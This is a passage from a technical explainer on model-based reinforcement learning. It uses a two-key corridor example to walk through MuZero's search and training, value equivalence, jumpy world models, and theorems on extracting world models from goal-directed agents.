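The agent can imagine any number of steps by repeatedly applying g to its own output, without producing a picture of what it would see. In the corridor, h might encode "cell 0, no key" as a vector, and four applications of g with the action "right" should predict rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The intermediate vectors need not correspond to cells. The original g is deterministic, so it cannot represent several possible outcomes of the same action.

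When f is applied only to s₀, it is a reactive policy with a value function, much like the pair of networks that PPO trains, and MuZero adds search to this.

### One search in the corridor

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of imagined futures, one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from s₀ and moves down the tree, at every point taking the action with the highest score

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

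Here Q(s, a) is the average result of earlier simulations that took this action, P(s, a) is the probability that the policy network gives it, N(s, a) is how often the search has tried it, and N(s) is the total for all actions in that state. The factor c starts at about 1.25 and grows very slowly. The score favours actions that have worked well so far, plus actions that the policy recommends but the search has rarely tried. (MuZero also rescales Q to between 0 and 1, which the corridor examples leave out.)

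When the simulation reaches an action that is not yet in the tree, the agent runs g and f once and adds the new hidden state to the tree. It then goes back up the path, adding the predicted rewards to the discounted value of the new state and updating the average value of each action along the path.

The table shows what single simulations from cell 0 would return in the original corridor, first with a value network that outputs zero everywhere and then with an accurate one.

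| Imagined sequence | Value network at zero | Accurate value network |
|---|---|---|
| left | 0 | 0.53 |
| right | 0 | 0.66 |
| left, left | 0 | 0.43 |
| right, right | 0 | 0.66 |
| right four times | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| left twice, right six times | 0.43 | 0.43 |

If the value network outputs zero and the policy gives both actions equal probability, the search spreads evenly over the tree. It completes the third level with its 14th simulation and the fourth with its 30th, so between the 15th and the 30th it tries "right" four times in a row and finds the reward. This raises the average for the first step right only a little, because the average includes many simulations that found nothing, but the rise is enough to draw later simulations towards that branch. The route through the left-hand key lies four levels deeper, and its reward would be smaller. With an accurate value network, two simulations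 are enough to compare 0.53 with 0.66.

The policy network can slow the search down. Suppose it still favours the nearest key and gives "right" a probability of only 0.10, while the first steps left and right always return their correct values of 0.53 and 0.66. The first 34 simulations would then all try "left". After 50 simulations, the search would have tried "left" 39 times and "right" 11. After 800, "right" would have about 70 per cent of the total. In board games, MuZero adds random noise during training so that actions with low probabilities can be tried sooner.

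MuZero samples the move it plays from these visit counts, favouring the most-visited action more strongly late in training. It then searches again from the next state.

### Training on reward, value and search results

MuZero trains all three networks together on stored episodes. For each stored position, it applies h once and then g for the next five actions that the agent really took. At every step it compares three predictions with what happened, so the loss is

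Σ over k from 0 to 5 of (reward error + value error + policy error),

plus a penalty on large weights. The reward target is the observed reward. The value target in Atari is the discounted reward over the next several steps plus the value that the search estimated at the end of them, while in board games it is the final result. The policy target is the set of visit counts from the search.

For an episode that went straight right from cell 0, the reward targets would be 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the value targets would be 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and then 0 at the end. If the search had returned counts of 39 and 11, training would raise the policy's probability for "right" from 0.10 towards 0.22. The next search would start from this better policy and produce a better target. Over many rounds, the reactive part of the agent learns to imitate the outcome of the search. In Atari games, Schrittwieser and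 colleagues found that a fully trained agent played well with the search cut to a single simulation, so a MuZero agent's good moves need not come from looking ahead.

### What the model can leave out

None of the three targets involves an observation, so the model can ignore everything that makes no difference to rewards, values and policies. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues made this idea precise in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The Bellman operator T performs one step of evaluating a policy π. It takes any function v that assigns a number to each state and returns, for each state, the expected reward for acting according to π plus γ times the expected v of the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if this step gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets.

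Adding policies or functions leaves fewer models that qualify. If the rewards are known, the number of free parameters in the remaining models is at most

|S| · (|S| · |A| − m · k),

where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, m the number of independent policies and k the number of independent functions. The corridor has 14 states, counting each cell with and without a key, and two actions. With the policies "always left" and "always right" and seven functions, up to 196 parameters can remain free, out of 364 for an unrestricted model. With 14 functions, only the true dynamics remain.

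Training for value equivalence is useful when a model is too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues trained models of limited size on a four-room grid, a ball-catching game and a task of balancing a pole on a cart. Models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than models of the same size trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible.

A planner mostly needs correct values, which is a weaker requirement than correct results for arbitrary functions. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) define a model as properly value equivalent if each policy in a given set has the same value function in the model as in the environment. Even when the set contains every possible policy, models with incorrect dynamics can meet this definition. One such model of a four-room grid includes many diagonal moves that the environment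 forbids, yet gives every policy the correct value. Any policy that is optimal in such a model is also optimal in the environment, so an agent can plan optimally with incorrect dynamics.

That guarantee holds only if the model is correct for all deterministic policies. The 2020 paper suggested that MuZero's training might cover enough policies and functions for planning. The 2021 analysis, which uses a simplified version of the algorithm, finds that minimising MuZero's loss constrains the model only for the policy that generated the data. When Grimm and colleagues also trained the model on the value functions of past policies, the median Atari score improved slightly.

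In the two-key corridor, a model does not need to represent the keys. Every route from cell 0 to the gem passes through cell 3, so the agent always has a key when it reaches the gem. A hidden state that contains only the distance to the gem therefore predicts every reward correctly for any sequence of actions from the start.

### Why a new goal can defeat the model

Suppose the same agent has a new goal, to bring a key back to cell 0. The best route goes through the left-hand key, takes four steps and is worth 0.66, while the route through the right-hand key is worth 0.53. The model that tracks only distance to the gem has the same hidden state at the start and end of this task. That state doesn't record whether the agent has a key, so a reward computed from it can't depend on having one. Search therefore can't distinguish the start from the end, however deep it goes and whatever reward function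 the designer supplies.

A model trained on the gem can omit the keys but doesn't have to. It may keep extra information because that information is easy to keep or helped earlier in training, so only inspection can show what a particular model contains.

One way to prepare for many goals is to give the networks the goal as an input and train them on many rewards. Each new goal adds value functions that the model must predict accurately. If bringing a key to cell 0 is among the training goals, the hidden state has to include whether the agent holds a key. The hidden state may still leave out information that none of the training goals depended on, so the model may fail on new goals that require it.

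Hindsight relabelling can supply many of those goals without new episodes, as it does for reactive policies, but it is more complicated with MuZero. Relabelling corrects the reward targets, but the stored visit counts came from a search for the original goal, so training on them would teach the policy to pursue the wrong goal. The agent would have to repeat the search with the new goal. MuZero Reanalyze, a variant that reruns searches on old episodes with the latest networks, already implements most of what this would require.

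Another option is to train the model to predict more than rewards, values and policies. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero with a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into observations. The decoder's loss compares the observation decoded after k imagined steps with the real one. For Atari, they added a second loss that pulls the hidden state predicted by g towards the one that h computes from the later observation. If the corridor agent can see whether it is carrying a key, a decoder loss encourages the model to track that information, and a designer can then define new rewards on the predicted observations. Predicting observations takes up capacity, but it doesn't necessarily weaken play. With the decoder, the agent was 89 rating points stronger at 9×9 Go. Its score fell from 383 to 359 in Breakout and rose from 3,733 to 4,529 in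 Ms. Pacman.

### Dreamer and latent planners

An agent can also learn a world model and use it only for training. The Dreamer series trains a policy on imagined episodes inside a learned model. When the agent acts, the policy picks the action directly, without rolling the model forward to compare imagined futures. The network that summarises observations may still run, since the policy needs its output. In the corridor, a Dreamer agent could imagine thousands of walks from cell 0, reinforce the ones that reach the gem in four steps, and then step right without planning. By the definitions used here, it is a model-based agent with a reactive policy.

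*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduces Dreamer 4, a recent version of Dreamer. A tokenizer compresses video frames into shorter representations, and a transformer predicts the next representations from the previous ones and the actions. The developers first train both on recorded videos and actions. They then add a policy and a reward model, with a task description as an additional input, and finally improve the policy through imagined episodes. The model has to predict video representations whether or not they affect the reward, so it is less able than MuZero's model to leave out an object such as a key.

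Latent planners search when they act, but they predict features instead of images. The TD-MPC family samples many action sequences, scores each by its predicted rewards plus a learned value for the final predicted state, carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again. Joint-embedding planners learn to predict the features of later observations and can search for actions whose predicted features are close to those of a goal image. Zidan and colleagues list Meta's V-JEPA 2 among the large pretrained models that now support robot planning.

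Planning by searching for states whose features match a goal image can fail when goals must be reached in order. Suppose the goal image shows the agent at the gem with a key, the corridor has only the left-hand key, and distance between features mostly reflects position. A planner that looks four steps ahead would walk to cell 4 without the key, because every step towards the key makes the match worse. To get the key first, it would need a longer search, a separate goal image for the key, or a learned value that reflects the benefit of the detour.

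### The limits of looking ahead

Errors accumulate when a model runs on its own output. If each imagined step has a 95 per cent chance of being correct, and one wrong step spoils the rest, a four-step prediction is right 81 per cent of the time and an eight-step prediction 66 per cent. MuZero trains its model over only five consecutive steps, fewer than the eight needed in the one-key corridor. Guei and colleagues find that its predictions get worse over longer rollouts, although the search corrects for much of this.

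Search is also slower than a reactive policy, which needs only one pass through its network per action. MuZero runs its dynamics and prediction networks up to 800 times per move in board games and 50 times in Atari. In an Atari game with 18 actions, 50 simulations spread evenly would try each first action once and then only 32 of the 324 possible two-action sequences, so the policy network has to direct the search to the few branches worth exploring.

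Even with two actions, the tree soon becomes too large to search fully. In the one-key corridor, a search that explores all branches evenly needs at least 255 simulations to find the eight-step route, and up to 510 in the worst case. With 50 simulations, it gets no further than five steps and finds no reward. A trained value network helps by estimating the reward beyond the steps searched. If it assigns 0.53 to being in cell −2 with the key, the search needs only two imagined steps to value going left at 0.81 × 0.53 = 0.43.

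The agent must have learned the value of 0.53 from earlier episodes, just as a reactive agent learns its values. On a long sequence of goals, MuZero therefore relies on search for the steps inside the tree and on stored experience for the steps after it. If someone moved the gem, the agent could adapt at once only if the model predicted the change and the tree reached far enough to include it. Beyond the tree, the old value would still guide the agent.

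### Models that jump ahead

One way to look further without taking more steps is to let each prediction cover many steps at once. Janner, Mordatch and Levine (2020), in *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction*, call their version a γ-model. It predicts the state in which the agent would be if the episode stopped at a random moment, with a probability of 1 − γ of stopping after each step:

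μ(s′ | s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ⁻¹ · p(the agent is in s′ after t steps).

In the corridor with γ = 0.9, a γ-model for "always right" would return cell 1 with probability 0.10, cell 2 with 0.09, cell 3 with 0.08 and the gem with 0.73, if the agent stays at the gem once it arrives. These probabilities are the visits in the successor representation, multiplied by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1. Unlike successor features, a γ-model produces sample states, which an agent can score with any reward function or use to start another prediction.

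The model is trained by bootstrapping, as in Q-learning. With probability 1 − γ, the target is the next observed state; otherwise, it is a state the model predicts from that next state. A larger γ makes training depend more on the model's own predictions but reduces the number of jumps needed later. To cover 95 per cent of a future with a discount of 0.99, a one-step model needs 299 steps. A model with γ = 0.9 needs 29 jumps, by the formula Janner and colleagues derive for chaining predictions. Errors can build up during training or use, and a larger γ shifts them towards training rather than eliminating them.

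A γ-model still depends on a policy, so the agent must know what it will do during the jump. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (Farebrother, Pirotta et al., 2026) trains a single model for many policies and time scales. Its method, CompPlan, evaluates plans that follow one policy for a random time, switch to a second, and so on. CompPlan samples a state from the first jump, starts the next jump there, and sums the rewards in the sampled states with weights that depend on the discount and the switching probabilities.

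Two familiar designs are extreme cases of this approach. If the agent switches after every step, it plans over single actions, as a one-step world model does. If it takes one action and then never switches again, it is using GPI. Between these extremes, the agent can find sequences that GPI misses. In the one-key corridor, for example, the plan "always left, then always right", with a 25 per cent chance of switching after each step, is worth about 0.25 from cell 0, where GPI gave only zeros. This is below the true value of 0.43 because the agent should switch exactly when it gets the key, and a random switch may come too early or too late. The estimate is still high enough to send the agent left, and the agent can correct the timing by replanning along the way.

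Farebrother and colleagues tested this with simulated four-legged robots in mazes and robot arms that rearrange cubes. The table shows success rates for policies trained to imitate recorded behaviour, both when used directly and when used as building blocks for CompPlan.

| Task | Policy used directly | With CompPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Large maze | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Giant maze | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Two cubes | 0.15 | 0.97 |
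| Three cubes | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| Four cubes | 0.00 | 0.76 |

How much planning helps depends on the stored policies. In the giant maze, planning hardly helped a policy trained by simple imitation, but it raised the success of a stronger, hierarchical policy from 0.42 to 0.79. Across all policies on the long tasks, CompPlan did 89 per cent better than GPI and 201 per cent better than planning over single actions. These relative gains are large partly because several of the policies almost never succeeded without planning.

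More accurate long-range predictions made little difference to planning. A training term that keeps short and long jumps consistent reduced prediction error by up to 28 per cent in the giant maze, but planning success improved by about 5 per cent on average. The plans used jumps of 50 to 100 steps, and the simpler model already ranked the options well enough at that range. Farebrother and colleagues set the switching probabilities by hand and leave to future work a model that learns when to switch from the state. Such a model could make the corridor agent turn round as soon as it has the key.

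## Theory: when skill at many goals implies knowledge of the dynamics

MuZero has a model by design, but its training may leave out parts of the dynamics. Conversely, if an agent built without a model does well on enough different goals, an observer may be able to reconstruct the whole transition function from its choices or stored values. Several theorems give conditions under which this is possible, and these require more than the ability to reach a few goals in order.

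### Why one goal may not be enough

In a deterministic maze with one rewarded goal, the optimal value of a state depends only on its distance from the goal. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that these values cannot be used to tell apart two states at the same distance. In the corridor without its keys, if the only reward is 1 for entering cell 1, a step right from cell 2 has a Q-value of 0.9³ = 0.73, because it leaves the agent two steps from the goal. Cell −1 is also two steps from the goal, so the Q-values would be the same if a step right from cell 2 transported the agent to cell −1.

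A second goal at cell 3 distinguishes the two outcomes. For that goal, the step right from cell 2 has a Q-value of 0.9, whereas a jump to cell −1 would have a Q-value of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. A single goal at the end of the corridor would also have worked, because every cell is at a different distance from it. The number of goals therefore matters less here than whether they give every possible outcome a different pattern of values.

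### Sequential goals and bounded regret

An observer may not have access to Q-values. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) work out what such an observer can learn from the agent's choices alone. They assume a finite environment with fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. There are no rewards or discounts. The agent receives a goal, observes the state fully, and either achieves the goal or fails.

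A simple goal specifies a set of states, or of state-action pairs, that the agent must reach now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal is an ordered list of simple goals, and its depth is the length of the list. If the agent misses a subgoal due at the next step, the whole sequence fails. A composite goal joins several sequences with "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions, each with the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, the robot has to pick the course of action more likely to succeed.

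The theorem applies to any agent with a deterministic goal-conditioned policy and bounded regret, however it was built or trained. Bounded regret means that, for every composite goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An agent with δ = 0 is optimal, and one with δ = 0.2 achieves at least 80 per cent of the best possible success rate.

The proof uses goals that make the agent commit to a prediction of how an action will turn out. Ordered lists of places would not be enough. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that walked back and forth between the ends of the plain corridor forever would visit any list of cells in order, with no regret. It would make the same moves for every goal, so comparing its moves across goals would reveal nothing about the dynamics.

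### Turning choices into probabilities

Suppose the corridor is slippery, and a step right from cell 0 reaches cell 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. An observer who wants to find this number can set a goal with ten attempts at that step, with a return to cell 0 after each. The agent achieves the goal in either of two ways:

- Its very first action is a step right, and at most k of the ten attempts reach cell 1.
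- Its very first action is a step left, and more than k of them do.

The agent cannot influence the attempts, so it does best by choosing the more probable option. Its first action shows which one it chose.

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | left |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | left |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | right |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | right |

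The observer raises k from 0 and notes when the agent's first action changes. An optimal agent switches actions at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 0.7. An agent with δ = 0.5 may pick an option that is only half as likely as the other, so it could switch anywhere from k = 6 to k = 8, giving an estimate of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the full transition function.

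Each attempt uses two subgoals, and the opening action adds one more, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. For a transition with true probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2 · P · (1 − P) / ((n − 1) · (1 − δ)) ).

These are the bounds for P = 0.5:

| Depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
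| 501 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

An error bound of 0.5 or more is uninformative here, because a guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. Greater depth can make up for poor performance. Even if an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals up to depth 501, the probability can be estimated from its behavior to within 0.10.

The bound is zero when P is 0 or 1, so in a corridor without slips the agent's choices determine the map exactly. An agent with any regret below 1 never chooses an impossible outcome over a certain one. Rare events are harder to estimate. If P = 0.01, an optimal agent at depth 51 may still leave an error of 0.02, twice the probability itself, so an agent can meet the condition without knowing that slips occasionally happen.

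The agent only needs to be competent at the composite goals the procedure uses. Letcher and colleagues put the number of these goals at the depth times the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which is still about 2,000 for the seven-cell corridor at depth 21.

### Agents that care only about the next step

The bound gives no information at depth 1. To find out whether this is a weakness of the proof, Richens and colleagues examine agents that are optimal only for goals due immediately after their first action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired state, but not how likely that outcome is. If all actions had identical effects, every choice would be optimal, whatever the probabilities were. The observer can never rule out this case, so the agent's choices put no limit on any transition probability, and the agent doesn't need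 a world model.

This leaves out agents that pursue a single distant goal, such as "eventually reach cell 4". Hindsight experience replay trains this kind of agent, but neither theorem establishes much about it, because the depth-1 bound is vacuous and the second result covers only goals that must be reached immediately.

### A test on agents that had a model

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states, 5 actions and at most five possible outcomes per action. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount. They used a simpler set of queries, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures, and looked for the lengths at which its preference changes. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

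| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The theorem guaranteed nothing about any of the agents, because they all failed completely on some goals. The errors were still small for agents with enough experience, which suggests that low average regret may be sufficient in practice. Increasing the query depth beyond 50 barely helped. The remaining error probably comes from gaps in what the agents had learned, because 500 steps spread over 100 state-action pairs allow only about five tries of each.

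However, these agents were model-based. Each one estimated a transition function from its experience and planned with it. The experiment shows that the extraction method can use an agent's choices alone to recover a model that the researchers knew was there, but it does not test whether model-free training produces such a model.

### Reading the Bellman equation backwards

Letcher and colleagues study model-free agents. Their method, P-learning, needs the agent's Q-values, its policy and the reward function for each goal. It keeps the Q-values fixed and adjusts a candidate transition function until the Bellman equation is satisfied, whereas Q-learning keeps the environment fixed and adjusts the Q-values.

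For a goal g, let m_g(s′) be what it is worth to arrive in state s′, which is γ times the reward there plus the value of continuing. The Bellman equation is then

Q_g(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · m_g(s′).

The observer knows every term in the Bellman equation except the transition probabilities. P-learning samples a state, an action and a goal, uses a candidate model to predict the next state, and compares the value of reaching that state with the agent's Q-value. It then adjusts the model to reduce the difference. It uses no observed transitions, so it cannot learn the dynamics from them as a model-based agent would.

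Every goal contributes one equation for each state and action, and there is one unknown probability for each possible next state. This explains why random dynamics require more goals:

| Dynamics, with finitely many states | Number of goals that suffices |
|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1 |
| At most N outcomes per action, observer knows which | N − 1 |
| At most N outcomes per action, observer doesn't know which | 2N − 1 |
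| Any probabilities | as many as there are states |

These numbers hold for almost every reward function. The exceptions are coincidental ties, as when the goal at cell 1 gives cells −1 and 3 the same value. Adding a little random noise to the rewards removes these ties.

Q-values must also be accurate enough to distinguish the states. In the deterministic corridor with a single goal at cell −2, arriving at cell 3 has a value of 0.53 and arriving at cell 4 has a value of 0.48. With one goal, the proof guarantees the right map if the Q-values are off by less than the smallest gap between such values divided by 2(1 + γ), which is 0.014 here. Each extra cell would shrink the smallest gap by 10 per cent, so one distant goal soon provides little information.

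With only one goal, even the Q-values of every policy may not determine the dynamics. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to one of three rooms that the agent can never leave, and which give rewards of 0, 1 and 2 per step. The expected reward at every later step is 1. It would also be 1 if the action led to the first or third room with probability one half each. The agent's later actions don't affect the reward, so the two worlds have identical Q-values for every policy and every discount factor. A second goal that gives a reward only in the second room would have different Q-values in the two worlds. Letcher and colleagues prove that a counterexample of this kind exists for any single reward function when there are at least four states.

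### Models extracted from trained agents

In FourRooms, a grid of four connected rooms, one goal was enough for almost perfect recovery when moves were deterministic. It took four goals when wind sometimes pushed the agent off course, and 20 with random teleporting.

Reacher is a more demanding case because its states are continuous. The agent controls a simulated arm with two joints and has to bring the fingertip to a target. Letcher and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent with hindsight relabelling on only four target positions, although the theory for this kind of reward requires goals that cover the whole state space, including velocities. The agent's Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model had an error of only 0.00012.

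Bad values can contain a good model, probably because Q-learning moves each Q-value towards the value of the state that really came next. Neighbouring Q-values can therefore fit the dynamics even if all of them are far from the true returns, and P-learning relies on this local fit. The fitting method may also help. Letcher and colleagues prove that, with a table of states, P-learning keeps part of its initial guess wherever the equations don't determine the answer. In Reacher, the form of the fitted model could have filled similar gaps.

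The team then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model, for three goals the agent had never pursued. The goals were a fingertip position twice as far out as any training target, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of joint velocities. All three policies came close to optimal in the real simulator. The velocity result is the most surprising, because no training reward had depended on velocity. The original agent did not reach these velocities, but a second agent did, which the team obtained by running a planning algorithm on the extracted model.

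Across networks of different widths and depths, agents with higher returns also had more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error. This doesn't show that the models helped the agents perform, because larger networks may have learned better Q-values, which would improve both return and model accuracy.

Letcher and colleagues also suggest that agents with different goals can encode similar models. In MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, they trained one agent on four positions and another on four velocities. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The models therefore shared most of their errors, which could come from the extraction method as well as from the agents.

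### Inverting the successor representation

An agent that stores an exact successor representation has enough information to determine the dynamics, even if the representation covers only one policy. The representation must be action-conditioned, with a separate row for each first action. Otherwise it describes only the transitions that the policy makes.

Let M be the table of expected discounted visits under the policy, and M_a the table for taking action a first and then following the policy. The agent counts its current state once, then moves to some next state and collects the visits that follow from there, so

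M_a = I + γ · P_a · M,

where P_a contains the transition probabilities for action a. Subtracting I, dividing by γ and multiplying by the inverse of M gives

P_a = (M_a − I) · M⁻¹ / γ.

M is always invertible because it is the inverse of I − γP. Lehnert and Littman (2019) give this derivation in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* and conclude that each transition table corresponds to exactly one action-conditioned successor representation.

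To apply the formula to the corridor, suppose the stored policy is "always right" and the observer wants to know where a step left from cell 0 leads.

| | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left from cell 0, then always right | 0 | 0.9 | 1.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Same row, minus the current visit, divided by 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

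The second row matches the stored row for cell −1 under "always right", so the step leads to cell −1. If the step were random, the result would be a weighted mixture of stored rows. No row is a mixture of the others, so only one set of weights fits, and those weights are the transition probabilities.

This is a special case of the rule about the number of goals. Each column of the table contains the Q-values for a goal that gives a reward of 1 for each visit to a particular state, so the table covers as many goals as there are states. Letcher and colleagues show that recovery always works when all these goals share one policy. If each goal has its own policy, recovery can fail in isolated cases. In their three-state example, it fails only when γ = 1/√2.

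A few successor features usually contain too little information to determine the dynamics. Suppose the agent predicts only discounted arrivals at the gem under "always right", which are 0.73 from cell 1, 0.81 from cell 2 and 0.9 from cell 3. An action that always leads to cell 2 then has the same successor features as one that leads to cell 3 with probability 0.47 and to cell 1 with probability 0.53. Adding a feature for cell −2 wouldn't help, because its value is zero from all three cells. If the observer knows that the dynamics are deterministic, a few features may be enough, just as one reward may be. Forward-backward representations have the same problem when they use fewer numbers per state than there are states, since the resulting table has no inverse.

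### What successor features can preserve

Lehnert and Littman nevertheless find a close connection between successor features and models of a compressed version of the task. They distinguish value-predictive representations, which keep enough information to predict the value of one policy, from reward-predictive representations, which keep enough to predict the expected reward after any sequence of actions.

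One example is a 3 × 3 grid with a reward for entering the right-hand column. The agent can ignore its row, which reduces the nine states to three, one for each column. From the left-hand column, the actions right, down, right give rewards of 0, 0 and 1 in both the full grid and the three-state version. The three-state version is enough to plan for this reward, but not to work out what "up" and "down" do in the full grid.

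They prove that, in a design they call the linear successor feature model, learning successor features is equivalent to learning a reward-predictive representation. By their analysis, earlier designs learn features that predict the value of the optimal policy, which is closer to model-free learning. Successor features can therefore support either approach, depending on how the agent learns its features. A reward-predictive representation also remains useful when the dynamics change, as long as the states it merges are still equivalent. In the grid, the agent could keep its three columns even if "left" and "right" swapped their effects.

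In the original corridor task, the distance to the gem is also a reward-predictive representation. Successor features built on it, like a MuZero model that tracks only this distance, could not handle a new goal involving a key.

### "No model-free path"

Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that there is no "model-free path to general agents", because no training method can produce an agent that generalises to long tasks unless the agent also learns the dynamics. Since learning the dynamics is unavoidable, they argue, designers lose a main reason for preferring model-free methods and might do better to address the problem directly. They add that the difficulty of modelling the real world limits how capable a general agent can be.

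Richens and colleagues' result is more informative than the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite to argue that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. They object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller has a deterministic policy. That policy could be to take the same action in every state, so the rule "step right" would count as a model of the corridor.

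According to the paper's limitations section, the theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it for planning, and it supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows. The proof also covers only fully observed environments, so how much an agent must learn about hidden parts of its surroundings remains open.

An agent can encode a model without using it. In the slippery corridor, for example, a lookup table with the right first action for each of the roughly 2,000 goals, plus simple rules for later moves, would satisfy the conditions. An observer could calculate the slip probability from the table, although no part of it predicts anything. Model-free training could in principle produce such a table. The theorem therefore implies that a general agent must contain the information, but it allows for training methods that never aim to learn a model.

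By Letcher and colleagues' count, even the small environment with 20 states and 5 actions requires about 100,000 goals at depth 51. An agent that succeeds on far more goals than it trained on must compute its answers from something more compact than a list, and a model that it consults would be an obvious candidate. This is a good reason to look for a model inside the network, but it is not part of the proof.

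### Where the assumptions fail

Many tasks with ordered goals are irreversible, so they violate the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other. In the corridor, an agent that has picked up a key cannot return to a state without one, and reaching the gem ends the episode. The observer's method needs repeated attempts at the same transition, but the agent can pick up its first key only once. Adding a reset to the environment would restore the assumption, but the agent would then have to be competent at goals that span many episodes.

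An agent trained on one fixed sequence doesn't have the required range of goals either. The policy "step right" is optimal for fetching a key and then the gem in the original corridor. The policy doesn't change when an observer sets another goal, so the observer can learn almost nothing from it about the left-hand key, the wall behind it or what a step left does. The same applies to DCIL-II, which learns a single sequence from a demonstration. To come close to what the theorem requires, an agent would have to succeed on all sequences of a given length, not just one long sequence.

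Even an agent that meets every assumption may fail to adapt when the environment changes. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to new dynamics requires causal knowledge of how variables affect each other, and that an agent can be optimal for every goal in the original environment without this knowledge.

A failed extraction does not show that an agent has no model. The agent could know the dynamics well but plan badly, in which case its regret would be high and its choices misleading. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a probe of the activations might find the model in such a case. They also offer a variant of the theorem for agents that act almost optimally according to their own model, which may be wrong. The same queries then recover the agent's model rather than the true dynamics.

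P-learning needs Q-values, so it doesn't apply to a policy trained with PPO, whose value function estimates the value of each state but not of each action. Letcher and colleagues also exclude partially observed tasks and have not tested the method on very large finite environments.

These results hold for any agent that meets their conditions, so they cannot be used to distinguish the three designs. A reactive policy trained on enough goals would pass the same extraction test as an agent that searches a world model. A MuZero agent trained on a single goal might do worse on that test than the reactive policy, because its model can omit whatever that goal does not require.

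In the one-key corridor, an agent can have the information it needs to plan and still not use it. Suppose the GPI agent stores exact, action-conditioned successor representations for "always left" and "always right", over states that include whether it holds a key. An observer could invert either representation, learn that a step left from cell −1 yields a key, and plan the eight-step route with value 0.43. The agent never does this calculation, so GPI still gives it no reason to go left from cell 0.

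## Experiments that compare the designs on the same tasks

An agent of any of the three designs may pass an extraction test, so researchers can learn little from such tests about what each design is good for. They can test this more directly by running the designs on the same task, changing something between training and testing, and seeing which ones still succeed. In the corridor, a researcher could move the gem, add a wall, or train only on walks of three steps. Researchers can also remove part of an agent, such as MuZero's search, and measure how much worse it performs. Both kinds of experiment require everything else to stay equal, which is difficult when the designs need different networks and training.

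### Removing the search from MuZero

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured what search contributes when nothing changes between training and testing. They trained MuZero on two Atari games, a small Pac-Man game called Minipacman, Sokoban, 9×9 Go and three simulated control tasks. MuZero normally uses search to set its policy network's targets and choose moves during training, and to choose moves at test time. The team switched each of these three uses on or off. Variants that didn't use search to set the targets still computed them by looking one step ahead, so even the weakest variant was not fully model-free. The scores are medians across tasks, where 0 is an untrained network and 100 is the full agent.

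| Search sets policy targets | Search picks training moves | Search picks test moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 46.7 |
| yes | no | no | 68.5 |
| no | yes | no | 66.7 |
| yes | yes | no | 90.3 |
| yes | yes | yes | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search comes from using it in training. The agent that scored 90.3 chose its moves at test time with the policy network alone, which made it a reactive policy. Search at test time was crucial only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum. Training often didn't require deep search either. Agents that looked only two steps ahead learned reasonable policies even in Sokoban and Go.

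With extra search at test time (625 simulations per move), the median score was 4.7 points below the normal agent's, possibly because errors in the learned model accumulated. But replacing that model with the true simulator raised the median by only about 2 points, so a better model would not have helped much in most of these tasks.

The value network was a more serious weakness. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which tries every action evenly, performance fell sharply, even with the true simulator. In Sokoban, the agent did much better by following its policy network without searching. The value network seems to have learned accurate values only for moves that the policy was likely to make, but breadth-first search relied on its estimates for the other moves too.

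### A new reward

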